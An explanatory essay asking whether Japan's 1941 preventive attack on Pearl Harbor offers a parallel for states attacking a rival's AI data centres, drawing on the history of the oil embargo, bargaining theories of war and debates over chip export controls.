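# Does Pearl Harbor show that an AI race could lead to an attack on a rival's computing power?

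## The attack of 1941 and the question about AI

Japanese carrier aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor, the American naval base in Hawaii, on 7 December 1941, bringing the United States into the Second World War. The decision to attack has puzzled historians, since American industry was about ten times the size of Japan's and several Japanese commanders had warned that they could not expect to win a long war. Japan's leaders went ahead because they believed that war with the United States was coming anyway, and because an American oil embargo left them less able to fight it with each month they waited.

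Governments competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could reason in a similar way. A government that expected a rival's AI to give the rival lasting power over it might prefer to attack the data centres that AI depends on while it still could. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the development of such AI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals.

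### Japan's road to war

Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. By the start of 1941 its army held much of northern and central China and all the major ports, but could not end the war. Japan had also sent troops into northern French Indochina (now Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia) and had signed an alliance with Germany and Italy in September 1940. The United States supported the Chinese government with money and later with arms, and it gradually stopped selling Japan aviation fuel, scrap iron, steel, copper and other materials.

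On 2 July 1941 an Imperial Conference, a meeting of ministers and military chiefs in the presence of the Emperor, approved the occupation of southern Indochina. From there Japanese forces could reach British Malaya, with its tin and rubber, and the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. In *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, the strategist Jeffrey Record (2009) points out that the conference did this before any oil embargo, and that those present accepted in writing the risk of war with Britain and the United States. But the earlier trade bans were already hurting Japan, and its leaders had good reason to expect harsher ones.

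President Franklin Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets in the United States. The order put all trade with Japan under government control (White House, 1941). Within about a week, American oil had stopped flowing to Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States.

At the Imperial Conference of 6 September, Japan's leaders agreed to complete preparations for war by the end of October while continuing to negotiate. If by early October they saw no prospect of getting their way through diplomacy, Japan would "forthwith decide upon war" (University of Virginia Law Library, *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, tentative English translation). Early October passed without that decision. On 12 October the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, raised the possibility of withdrawing troops from China, and the army minister, Hideki Tojo, strongly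 opposed it. Konoe's cabinet resigned, and Tojo became prime minister on 18 October.

The Imperial Conference of 5 November approved two last offers to the United States, Draft A and, if that failed, Draft B. Under Draft A, according to the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records' *Data commentary*, Japan would have kept troops in parts of northern China and on the island of Hainan for about 25 years after a peace treaty and withdrawn the rest within two years. If diplomacy had not succeeded by 30 November, Japan would go to war in early December. According to the judges of the postwar Tokyo tribunal, in Famous Trials' *Judgment of the IMTFE*, the navy's chief of staff left the conference and told Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of the Combined Fleet, to issue the war order. Yamamoto did so that day, before the United States had answered.

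On 26 November the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, rejected Draft B and handed Japan's envoys a counterproposal headed "tentative and without commitment". Japan was to withdraw all its forces from China and Indochina and to support no Chinese government except the Nationalist one. In return the United States would release the frozen funds and negotiate a trade agreement. Japan's leaders concluded there was nothing left to negotiate.

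By then the carriers were already at sea. According to JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, a chronology in Japanese time, the strike force left its anchorage in the Kuril Islands on 26 November and Hull presented his note on the morning of the 27th. The note therefore cannot be why the ships sailed, but it may be why nobody called them back, since the force had orders to turn round if the talks succeeded at the last moment. A final Imperial Conference decided on war on 1 December, and the attack came on 7 December in Hawaii, which was 8 December in Japan. Yamamoto had the limited aim of keeping the American fleet out of action for at least six months while Japan conquered Southeast Asia, which is why Record describes Pearl Harbor as a flanking raid in support of the main campaign.

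### Compute and the companies that use it

The AI industry uses "compute" to mean the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the data centres that house them. In training, a computer processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts the system's internal settings until its answers improve. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that for at least a decade, developers have been able to steadily improve performance by using more data and computing power. Better methods get more out of the same chips, but a developer with little compute is still at a serious disadvantage.

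By December 2025 a single site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, was running about 100,000 Nvidia chips and had more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, put 2026 spending on such clusters by America's biggest technology companies at some $670 billion, about 2 percent of the country's economic output. They estimate that in 2025 the United States hosted around three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute and the European Union less than 5 percent. Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world total.

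Few companies can make the chips. According to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), American firms such as Nvidia produce most of the world's advanced AI compute together with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. A government can therefore try to restrict a rival's supply through export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes guarding advanced AI chips as governments guard enriched uranium, because chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects. Compute is open to attack for the same reason. A data centre has a fixed location, uses a lot of electricity and takes around two years to build even in the fastest countries.

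At the end of 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest publicly released models. Lawfare, a security and law publication, has put Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba only a few months behind. A rival's compute may be located in another country. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* notes that Alibaba and ByteDance, another large Chinese technology company, have trained models on American chips in data centres in third countries. An attack on "Chinese compute" might therefore hit a country that is not involved in the dispute.

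These developers are all companies, but a foreign government may see them as part of the state. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Patell and Guest (2026) use this episode in *Demonstrating Restraint* to argue that a rival might fear the American government because of what American companies build, even if the government's links to those companies were weak.

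### Why being overtaken might matter so much

AI companies overtake one another every few months without anyone going to war over it. The fear that a race could lead to war rests on forecasts about more capable systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most mental work, though definitions vary in strictness. Rendall and colleagues require it to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in almost every field.

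A small lead in AI might quickly become a large one. AI systems already do much of the programming needed to build AI. If they came to do most of the research as well, each generation could speed up work on the next, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. A developer a few months ahead when this began might then pull further ahead, because its better systems would be doing better research. Sceptics reply that new ideas still have to go through testing, procurement and manufacturing, which will not speed up to match.

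The extreme case of this reasoning is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, use a demanding definition, under which the holder can get its way "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI could provide such an advantage, because the leading state would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept, and many difficult technical conditions would have to hold at once. But a government decides whether to attack based on what it believes, and Patell and Guest worry that a rival might fear for its country's survival even if the danger were technically impossible.

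### Preventive and preemptive attack

A state attacks preemptively when it believes that its enemy is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egypt's airfields on 5 June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, though historians still argue about whether Egypt meant to invade. A state attacks preventively when no enemy attack is imminent but it expects the balance of power to shift against it. Israel did this in June 1981, when its aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor before it began operating.

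The preventive label fits Japan's decision for war fairly well. Roosevelt did not want a war in the Pacific while Germany was winning in Europe, and no American attack was on its way. Japan's leaders saw an enemy rearming far faster than they could, so Record writes of "the logic of preventive war". Yet he also says that Japan's naval leaders thought it imperative to preempt the United States, and Edwin Layton, whom he quotes, calls the attack a preemptive strike. Their reasoning is that Japan was about to invade British and Dutch colonies and its navy assumed the United States would intervene. On that view, the raid forestalled American military action that was only weeks away. But that action would have been a response to Japan's own invasion, and Roosevelt himself was unsure that Congress would vote for war over European colonies. "Preemptive" at best describes why Japan included the American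 fleet among its targets, while the decision to go to war in 1941, rather than later or not at all, was preventive.

Writers on AI use "preemptive" and "preventive" just as loosely. In the 2025 Perry World House volume, "preemptive war" means military action to stop another state from achieving AI that would be an intolerable future threat. By the ordinary definitions, that is preventive war.

### The proposed parallel

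The comparison between 1941 and AI has three parts:

- The oil embargo corresponds to export controls on AI chips. In both cases a stronger power cuts off a supply that the weaker one needs and cannot yet produce for itself in sufficient quantity.
- The belief that war with the United States was inevitable corresponds to a belief that the rival's AI will inevitably overtake one's own. In both cases waiting seems to make things worse.
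- The American fleet at Pearl Harbor corresponds to the rival's compute, as the target of a sudden first blow.

People who draw the comparison often have only the embargo in mind. The investor Ray Dalio said in 2023 that "Chips is like oil back then" (Fortune, 2023). He was warning that American controls could raise tensions with China, and his reported remarks don't mention attacks on data centres. An opinion article in 19FortyFive goes a little further and likens China's sense of humiliation, and its conviction that it deserves to be a great power, to Japan's before the war. Neither comparison shows that Chinese leaders expect to lose an AI race permanently.

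A state might also fear being overtaken without being under an embargo, as the United States might if China caught up. The fleet at Pearl Harbor is an imperfect match for computing power. Japan struck ships that stood in the way of its conquests, whereas an attacker today would strike the source of the power it feared. The closer equivalent in 1941 would have been the American shipyards, which Japan could not reach.

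There is already some evidence that an attack on a rival's computing power is conceivable. During the war with the United States that began in 2026, an Iranian drone struck a data centre belonging to Amazon's cloud business, and Iran's military publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates. Iran treated data centres as targets, although it was not trying to avoid being overtaken in AI.

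Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would raise the risk of war, partly by feeding fears that the balance of power was shifting. They could be right even if the risk rose only from very small to small. The hardest question is whether an attack is actually likely. Patell and Guest note that researchers differ dramatically on this, with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors giving preventive conflict a high probability and Burdette and his co-authors giving it a low one. Pearl Harbor bears most directly on whether an attack is conceivable. It proves that a government can knowingly attack a much stronger country, but a single case cannot show how often governments in that position do so.

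## When striking first looks better than waiting

If two governments both know that a war would be destructive, they should be able to agree on roughly the outcome they expect from it and avoid the losses. For Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the central puzzle about war is why they sometimes fail to do this. His answer also gives the conditions under which a government that expects to grow weaker might rationally attack first.

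### Why rivals usually gain from a deal

Fearon imagines two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with a 50 percent chance of winning. On average, each would win $50 by fighting, or $30 after the $20 cost. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each of them more than that leaves both better off than a fight.

The same holds for unequal rivals. Suppose one state would win a war with probability p, and the war would do the two sides harm worth c₁ and c₂, measured as shares of what they are disputing. Both sides then prefer to war any deal that gives the first state a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂. A weak state gets a worse deal than a strong one, but it still does better than it would by fighting. So neither Japan's weakness nor its dislike of the American terms can explain why it attacked.

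Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that two sides could compromise even over something only one of them can hold, such as a throne or a holy place. They could draw lots, with the same odds that a war would give them and none of the destruction. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize.

Governments can also fail to reach a good deal because they hide what they know. Each side has private knowledge of its forces and willingness to fight, and reasons to bluff or keep quiet. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about the forces in the region. Russia made no real compromises because it did not believe Japan would dare to attack, and Japan could hardly correct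 that belief without endangering its plans.

AI could make such misjudgments more common, because its abilities are hard to measure. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that there is no obvious way to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. He is writing about a war between AI systems and humanity, but two governments comparing their AI programmes would have the same difficulty.

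Hidden information explains only part of why Japan attacked in 1941. Fearon lists the attack among wars commonly blamed on one side misjudging the other's will to fight, in this case American willingness to fight a long war in the Pacific. But Japan's leaders knew how much larger American industry was. Two sides can also fail to reach a deal when they know everything about each other.

### Why a rising power's promises are worth little

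A declining power may prefer to fight now because a rising one cannot credibly promise not to exploit its later strength. Researchers call this a commitment problem. It arises because no court or police force can hold a powerful state to its word. Both states would prefer a guarantee of future restraint to a war, but as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know that the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

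In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have gained great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil, though it would not have invaded. A government that fell far behind in AI might similarly worry about what its rival could demand.

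Fearon puts the condition for preventive war in a formula. In each period the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either gives in or fights. The winner of a war gets its way from then on. The rising state's chance of winning is p₁ now and will be p₂ from the next period onwards. The war would cost the declining state c. A number between 0 and 1, written δ, measures how much the states value a benefit in the next period compared with the same benefit today. The declining state attacks at once if

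δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

In words, the declining state attacks if its coming loss of power is too large relative to the harm it would suffer in a war. The formula already includes the greatest concession the rising state can make at the start, giving up everything in dispute for the first period. The rising state cannot credibly promise more, because later it will demand as much as it can get without provoking a war.

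Suppose, for illustration, that the disputed territory is worth 1 a year and δ is 0.9, so holding it forever is worth 10. The rising state's chance of winning a war will go from 0.5 to 0.7, and a war would do the declining state damage worth 2. The left side of the formula is then 0.13 and the right side is 0.02, so the declining state attacks. War is worth 3 to it, while the best peace it can count on is worth 1.9. Both states would do better by splitting the territory equally for good, which would give each of them 5, but the rising state would break that agreement as soon as it could. If the rising state's chance of winning were going to rise only to 0.55, the left side would be slightly negative and the declining state would not attack.

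Powell gives a more general condition:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁(t) is what the rising state could secure by fighting now, and M₁(t+1) is what it could secure by fighting one period later. M₂(t) is what the declining state could secure by fighting now, and B is the total value of everything the two states have to share, now and in the future. The left side measures how much the rising state's power is about to grow. The right side measures how much the two states would lose by fighting. War follows when the shift in power is larger than that loss, because the rising state then cannot credibly offer its rival enough to prevent an attack.

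A simpler version applies to states that care almost as much about the future as about the present. If war destroys a fraction d of what they are disputing, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ, the states fight when Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a fifth of the total, the chance of winning has to shift by more than 25 percentage points. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, since a probability cannot rise by more than 1. Fearon's formula instead treats the damage from war as a one-time loss, which is tiny compared with the value of an endless future, so it implies that very patient states would fight over nearly any loss of power. Powell's assumption of lasting destruction seems better suited to a war that would ruin both countries for a long time.

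The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If power changes slowly, the two sides can adjust their bargain a little at a time. Goldstein quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that a rapid shift leaves a declining state less time to build up its strength, find allies or reach a settlement. An intelligence explosion would be a rapid shift. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, on the online forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. If AI instead spread gradually through national economies, the theory would predict much less danger, even if one country ended up equally far ahead.

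Bargaining is also harder when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the advantage to press for more, and the two countries went to war. An agreement to shut down data centres or hand over chips could have the same problem, because the government that gave them up would be weaker in the next round of talks. Fearon thinks a rising state can still avoid an attack by giving away or limiting some of the sources of its new strength. European powers used to do something similar when they gained territory and allowed their rivals "compensation".

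An advantage to attacking first creates a similar problem, because a government that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first. Suppose a state's chance of winning is 2f higher if it attacks first than if its enemy does. Powell finds that patient states then fight when 2f(1 − d) > d, the earlier condition with 2f in place of Δ. Fearon doubts that this temptation alone has caused wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, they did not think that one side was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed.

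Fear of decline appears to be a more common motive. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon also notes Levy's view that this fear is rarely enough to cause a war on its own.

### A two-step model of Japan's choice

The numbers in this illustrative model are made up and do not estimate Japan's real chances. A government that expects to grow weaker can strike now or wait. Its chance of winning a war is p₁ now and a lower p₂ later. The cost of war is c, the chance that war will come later anyway is q, and the value of continued peace is s. A value of 1 means getting everything in dispute and 0 means losing all of it, though the cost of war can push the total below 0.

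Striking now is worth p₁ − c. Waiting is worth q(p₂ − c) + (1 − q)s, which is the average of a later war and continued peace, weighted by how likely each of them is. The government does better by striking when

q > (s + c − p₁) / (s + c − p₂)

If s = 0.6, c = 0.3, p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.1, then striking now is worth 0, a later war is worth −0.2 and peace is worth 0.6. The formula gives 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so the government should strike only if it thinks the chance of a later war is above 75 percent.

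An embargo makes peace less attractive. If it cuts s to 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.6. A government that put the chance of a later war at 70 percent would have waited before the embargo but would strike after it, even though its forces were no stronger and its view of the enemy's plans had not changed. An oil embargo also weakens the forces that would fight the later war. If p₂ falls to 0 as well, the threshold falls to 0.5.

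| Situation | s | c | p₁ | p₂ | Strike if the chance of later war is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the embargo | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% |
| Embargo makes peace worse | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 60% |
| Embargo also weakens the armed forces | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 50% |
| No embargo, but war costs three times as much | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 86% |

With these numbers, the embargo means that leaders need to be less certain of a later war before an attack seems worthwhile. The embargo alone is not a sufficient reason for war, because a government that saw no chance of a later war would still prefer a poor peace worth 0.3 to a strike worth 0. In the Perry World House volume, the political scientist Karl Mueller uses Japan in 1941 as his example of how desperation has led states to launch disastrous wars. He points out that a decision to attack is always a choice between attacking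 and living with the status quo. A rival can therefore discourage an attack by making peace more bearable as well as by making war worse for the attacker.

Keeping up defences year after year can make peace less attractive too. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. He worried that this cost might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the government would then have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. Powell uses the letter to show that a state can be tempted to attack even when it expects deterrence to work. The letter is evidence that the temptation existed, but the United States did not attack, so it is not evidence that the temptation was strong.

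In the model, a government that is certain war will come (q = 1) must choose between p₁ − c if it strikes now and p₂ − c if it waits. The cost of war, c, appears in both, so it cancels out, and the government should strike whenever p₁ is greater than p₂. A 5 percent chance of victory now is better than a 1 percent chance later, however terrible the war would be. Japan's leaders could therefore believe that they would probably lose and still think it reasonable to attack, since the American navy was going to outgrow theirs.

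But if s is 0.6 and c is 0.9, a government with those 5 and 1 percent chances should strike only if it thinks a later war is more than 97 percent likely. The worse the war looks, the surer its leaders must be that it is coming, so the argument for a hopeless attack depends almost entirely on whether they are right that war is inevitable.

### When the danger is a rival's better AI

Being overtaken in AI would not itself be a war. The rival would have better systems, and perhaps a stronger economy and army, but the government that had fallen behind would still have something left, with value v. If q is now the chance of being overtaken, waiting is worth qv + (1 − q)s. Striking is still worth p₁ − c, where p₁ is now the chance that the attack keeps the rival from getting ahead. This formula is generous to striking, because an attack might only delay the rival.

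If the government is certain that its rival will overtake it, it should strike only when p₁ − c is greater than v. The cost of war no longer cancels out, because only one of the two choices involves a war. If p₁ and c are both 0.3, as before, v has to be below 0, so falling behind has to be worse than losing everything in dispute.

The risk of nuclear retaliation might raise c to 2 even if retaliation is unlikely, since a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 is an average loss of 2. Striking is then worth 0.3 − 2, or −1.7, so the government should strike only if v is below −1.7.

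The comparison with 1941 has a serious weakness, because believing that war is inevitable and believing that a rival's AI will inevitably pull ahead can lead to different decisions. Japan's leaders could accept the harm of a war because they expected to suffer it anyway. A government that expects to be overtaken can avoid that harm by doing nothing, so to choose an attack it must also believe that life under the rival's lead would be terrible.

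A rival with a commanding lead might not leave much for anyone else. In Fearon's model, the stronger state raises its demands until the weaker one is barely willing to accept them instead of fighting. Peace is then worth no more to the weaker state than the later war would be, so v equals p₂ − c and the cost of war cancels out again. But these demands cannot push v below 0, because the rival cannot take more than everything in dispute. For v to fall to −1.7, the rival would have to threaten something much larger, such as the country's independence or the lives of its people.

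In a piece for Perry World House thirty years after his original article, Fearon gave reasons to think v would stay fairly high for a state with nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He argues that advanced AI would not change this, because destroying all of a well-prepared country's nuclear weapons would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could test the attack beforehand. On this view, a nuclear power that fell behind in AI might lose influence and some disputed territory but would keep its independence.

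*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the opposite assumption, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a state with nuclear weapons. A government about to lose the race would then see its rival's project as a threat to its own existence. It might prefer a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and hope that the fear of nuclear war would restrain its rival's response as well. In the model, v is very low and c is lower than it would be under full nuclear retaliation.

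Their conclusion follows if the assumption is true, but they do not try to show that it is. They take it from people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, and use it to argue that such a race would be self-defeating. They also think that if AI improved military power only gradually, other states could probably keep up. They disagree with Fearon mainly about whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

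### Mistakes, politics and negotiation

The model assumes that leaders estimate p₁, p₂, q, c and v sensibly, but they may not. A government that wrongly thinks being overtaken means conquest will base its decision on a mistaken value of v. Leaders may also be slow to correct their mistakes. If they reasoned as theorists assume, an enemy's refusal to back down should sometimes make them less confident of winning, since it suggests that the enemy is stronger than they thought. Fearon wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis.

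The model also assumes that a country has one set of interests. Fearon assumes the same, though he says domestic politics is very important in practice. Powell shows how domestic politics can produce a war that neither country as a whole would want. A faction in power may prefer to fight if victory would improve its chances of staying in power, because it would then get a larger share of a smaller total. Its opponents could compensate it for keeping the peace, but they cannot credibly promise to continue once they are in office. A government whose leaders had tied their reputation to winning an AI race might have a similar reason to take risks that were bad for the country.

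A single number for the chance of winning does not show what a victory would achieve. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves a commitment problem unless the fighting destroys one of the states. If both survive, the stronger one may recover, and the original problem would then return. This was a serious difficulty for Japan, which could not destroy the United States, and it would also be one for an attacker whose rival could rebuild its data centres.

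Gartzke (1999) makes a different criticism in *War Is in the Error Term*. He argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, a model like this one can help identify dangerous situations but cannot predict which will end in an attack.

The largest omission is negotiation. Japan could have accepted a settlement that involved leaving China, and rivals in AI could agree to slow down or to limit what they build. Katzke and Futerman describe the race for superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each side does best by copying the other, so they could avoid a race if each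 could reliably check that the other was holding back.

This depends on the payoffs they chose. If a government thought that winning the race alone was worth more than 10, it would want to race even against a rival that held back, and a promise of restraint would again be hard to believe. Distrust alone can also defeat an agreement. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will build one.

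## Oil in 1941 and AI chips now

The American oil embargo of 1941 made peace worse for Japan and weakened the forces it would need in a later war. American controls on AI chips also keep a rival short of something its leaders consider vital, but chips differ from oil in ways that change what the rival could gain by fighting.

### From scrap iron to oil

In July 1939 the United States gave notice that it would end its commercial treaty with Japan, which left it free to restrict trade from January 1940. Six months later Congress gave Roosevelt the power to ban exports of anything vital to national defence. The restrictions then grew in stages, which Record sets out:

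| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| July 1940 | Ban on high-octane aviation gasoline, some lubricants and certain grades of steel and scrap iron |
| September 1940 | Ban on all scrap iron |
| December 1940 | Ban on iron ore, steel and steel products |
| January 1941 | Ban on copper, brass, bronze, zinc, nickel and potash |
| July 1941 | Freeze of Japanese assets |
| August 1941 | Officials approve no further oil sales |

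The scrap iron ban forced Japanese steelmakers to use up their stocks and run their mills well below capacity. Copper was another serious loss, since the United States had supplied 80 percent of what Japan needed. But American factories needed the same metals for rearmament, so most of these bans were not purely sanctions.

The US ban of July 1940 covered only some fuels, and Japan kept buying and stockpiling the others for another year. According to the State Department's *The Export of Petroleum Products to Japan*, officials then licensed about 9.2 million barrels of gasoline for Japan, more than twice what it had imported from all countries in a normal year before the war. About 4 million barrels had already been shipped, and the department expected to have to approve another 2 million unless the government tightened the rules.

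Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil, and 75 to 80 percent of those imports came from the United States, which produced 63 percent of the world's oil in 1940. The Dutch East Indies produced only 3 percent, but they were the only other convenient source that could meet Japan's needs.

### How a limited freeze became an embargo

Roosevelt intended the asset freeze of July 1941 to give him control over Japan's purchases of American oil, not to stop them all. *Statement on the Executive Order on Freezing Japanese and Chinese Assets* (Roosevelt, 1941) presented it as the same measure he had taken against various European countries in June. Privately, he described it as a noose around Japan's neck that he would "jerk now and then". Japan would need permission for each purchase, so he could tighten or loosen the supply.

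On 31 July the under secretary of state, Sumner Welles, asked Roosevelt to settle the details. In *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*, he proposed banning any fuel good enough for aircraft and limiting other oil products to 1935–36 quantities. Roosevelt approved this with the note "SW OK. FDR".

Japanese buyers then needed both an export licence for the oil and a permit to release frozen dollars to pay for it. On 7 August the Treasury Department (1941) told the State Department that it would deny applications to pay for petroleum unless the buyer already had an export licence. The Treasury had also not yet decided whether Japan could use frozen accounts while it had other money available in the Americas. An application could therefore stall at several points without anyone announcing an embargo. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, and Henry Morgenthau,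 the treasury secretary, had wanted harsh sanctions for years. According to Record, they used the procedure to turn down every request.

Historians disagree about whether anyone planned for the freeze on Japanese assets to become an oil embargo. An Jae-ik (안, 2024) describes the two standard accounts in a Korean study, *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지*. Anderson blames a "bureaucratic tangle", while Utley holds that Acheson imposed the embargo on his own authority. Both think that Roosevelt and his senior colleagues meant some oil shipments to Japan to continue.

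Roosevelt found out about the embargo after returning from an August meeting with Winston Churchill, and he let it stand. His reasons remain unclear. He may have thought reversing it would look like a retreat, or that war was now coming and Japan should have as little oil as possible when it began. He also needed the support of cabinet hardliners for his policy in Europe. One of them, the interior secretary Harold Ickes, favoured a preventive war against Japan.

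The officials who wanted a full embargo expected Japan to back down. Acheson thought no rational Japanese leader could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. A State Department memorandum argued that Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely to respond to an oil embargo by promptly attacking the Dutch East Indies. In a Pacific war, it reasoned, Japan would be open to attack from all sides. But Roosevelt had predicted in October 1940 that cutting off the oil would force Japan to attack the Indies, and he repeated this two days after ordering the freeze. In early November 1941, Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, warned that Japan might risk national suicide rather than yield to foreign pressure.

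Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too, and together the three governments cut off half to three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade. Japan had stored enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use, but for much less time if it went to war in Southeast Asia. On 6 September Teiichi Suzuki, the head of Japan's planning board, told the Imperial Conference that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict controls on civilian use. Two months later Tojo said that the armed forces would have no oil in two years. The two men's estimates differ, but either one gave Japan's leaders a date after which their navy could not fight.

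### The terms for lifting it

Japan could have had the oil back if it had met American demands to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw its troops from China and Indochina. Japan's leaders saw this as giving up everything they had won since 1937. They also feared that if an embargo could drive them out of China, the United States might later use another to make Japan give up Manchuria, Korea or Taiwan. This was a commitment problem in reverse, since the United States had no convincing way to promise that it would not use oil as a weapon again.

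In November both governments considered a smaller, temporary deal. In Draft B, Japan offered to move its troops out of southern Indochina at once (HyperWar Foundation, *Draft Proposal Handed by the Japanese Ambassador (Nomura)*, 1941). Both countries would promise not to advance further into Southeast Asia or the South Pacific. In return the United States would restore trade, supply "a required quantity of oil" and do nothing to hinder peace between Japan and China, which presumably meant ending its aid to the Chinese government.

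On 26 November the Japanese Government (1941) cabled its embassy in Washington that it wanted 4 million tons of oil a year from the United States, the average for 1938 to 1940, and hoped for another million from the Dutch East Indies. The American share was to include aviation gasoline.

Hull, meanwhile, had been working on a three-month truce. Under the State Department's *Draft of Proposed "Modus Vivendi" With Japan*, dated 22 November, the United States would have lifted the freeze and kept only its ordinary export controls. Two days later the offer was narrower. Casey (1941), Australia's envoy in Washington, reported in the cable *Mr R. G. Casey, Minister to the United States* that Japan would have to leave southern Indochina and keep no more than 25,000 troops in the whole colony. It would receive food, medicine, some cotton and a monthly supply of oil for civilian needs such as fishing,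 transport and heating.

Civilian oil would still have helped the Japanese navy, because each barrel imported for fishing boats was one Japan did not have to take from storage. But Japan would have received little of it during the truce. Casey pointed out that Japanese tankers would need about a month to reach the United States, and he thought the main benefit would be time.

The Chinese ambassador wanted a far lower limit on Japanese troops. Hull dropped the truce plan without showing it to Japan, and on 26 November he handed over his proposal for a general settlement instead. The 22 November draft of that proposal had asked Japan to withdraw from China "excluding Manchuria", whose future it would negotiate separately. Hull's staff removed the exception, and the final version, the State Department's *United States Note to Japan* (1941), asked for withdrawal from "China". Japan's leaders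 could read that as including Manchuria. Nobody can know whether they would have accepted the truce and recalled the fleet.

### How much the embargo explains

Record concludes that Japan chose war out of pride and because the United States was threatening to destroy its economy. He thinks the embargo was meant to deter Japan but provoked it, and that sanctions this severe can amount to an act of war. But he calls Japanese aggression the root cause. Given Japan's ambitions and its alliance with Hitler, he thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941.

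The main argument for blaming Japan's earlier expansion is that its leaders approved the move into southern Indochina more than three weeks before the freeze. They had long wanted an empire to end their dependence on American goods.

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Japan's earlier ambitions explain why it wanted Southeast Asia and why the American terms were so hard to accept, but not why it had to decide in the autumn of 1941. It had to decide then because its oil stock was shrinking. Without the embargo, Japan's leaders could have waited to see whether Germany defeated the Soviet Union.

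In *When Trade Leads to War*, the political scientist Dale Copeland (2022) offers a theory that covers both the embargo and the earlier expansion. He argues that leaders respond mainly to the trade they expect in the future. A country that depends heavily on imports will stay peaceful if its leaders expect to keep receiving them. If they expect to lose those imports, they foresee economic and then military decline, and they may use force while they still can. This fits Japan's decision to occupy southern Indochina, which it made while American oil was still flowing but after a year of new bans.

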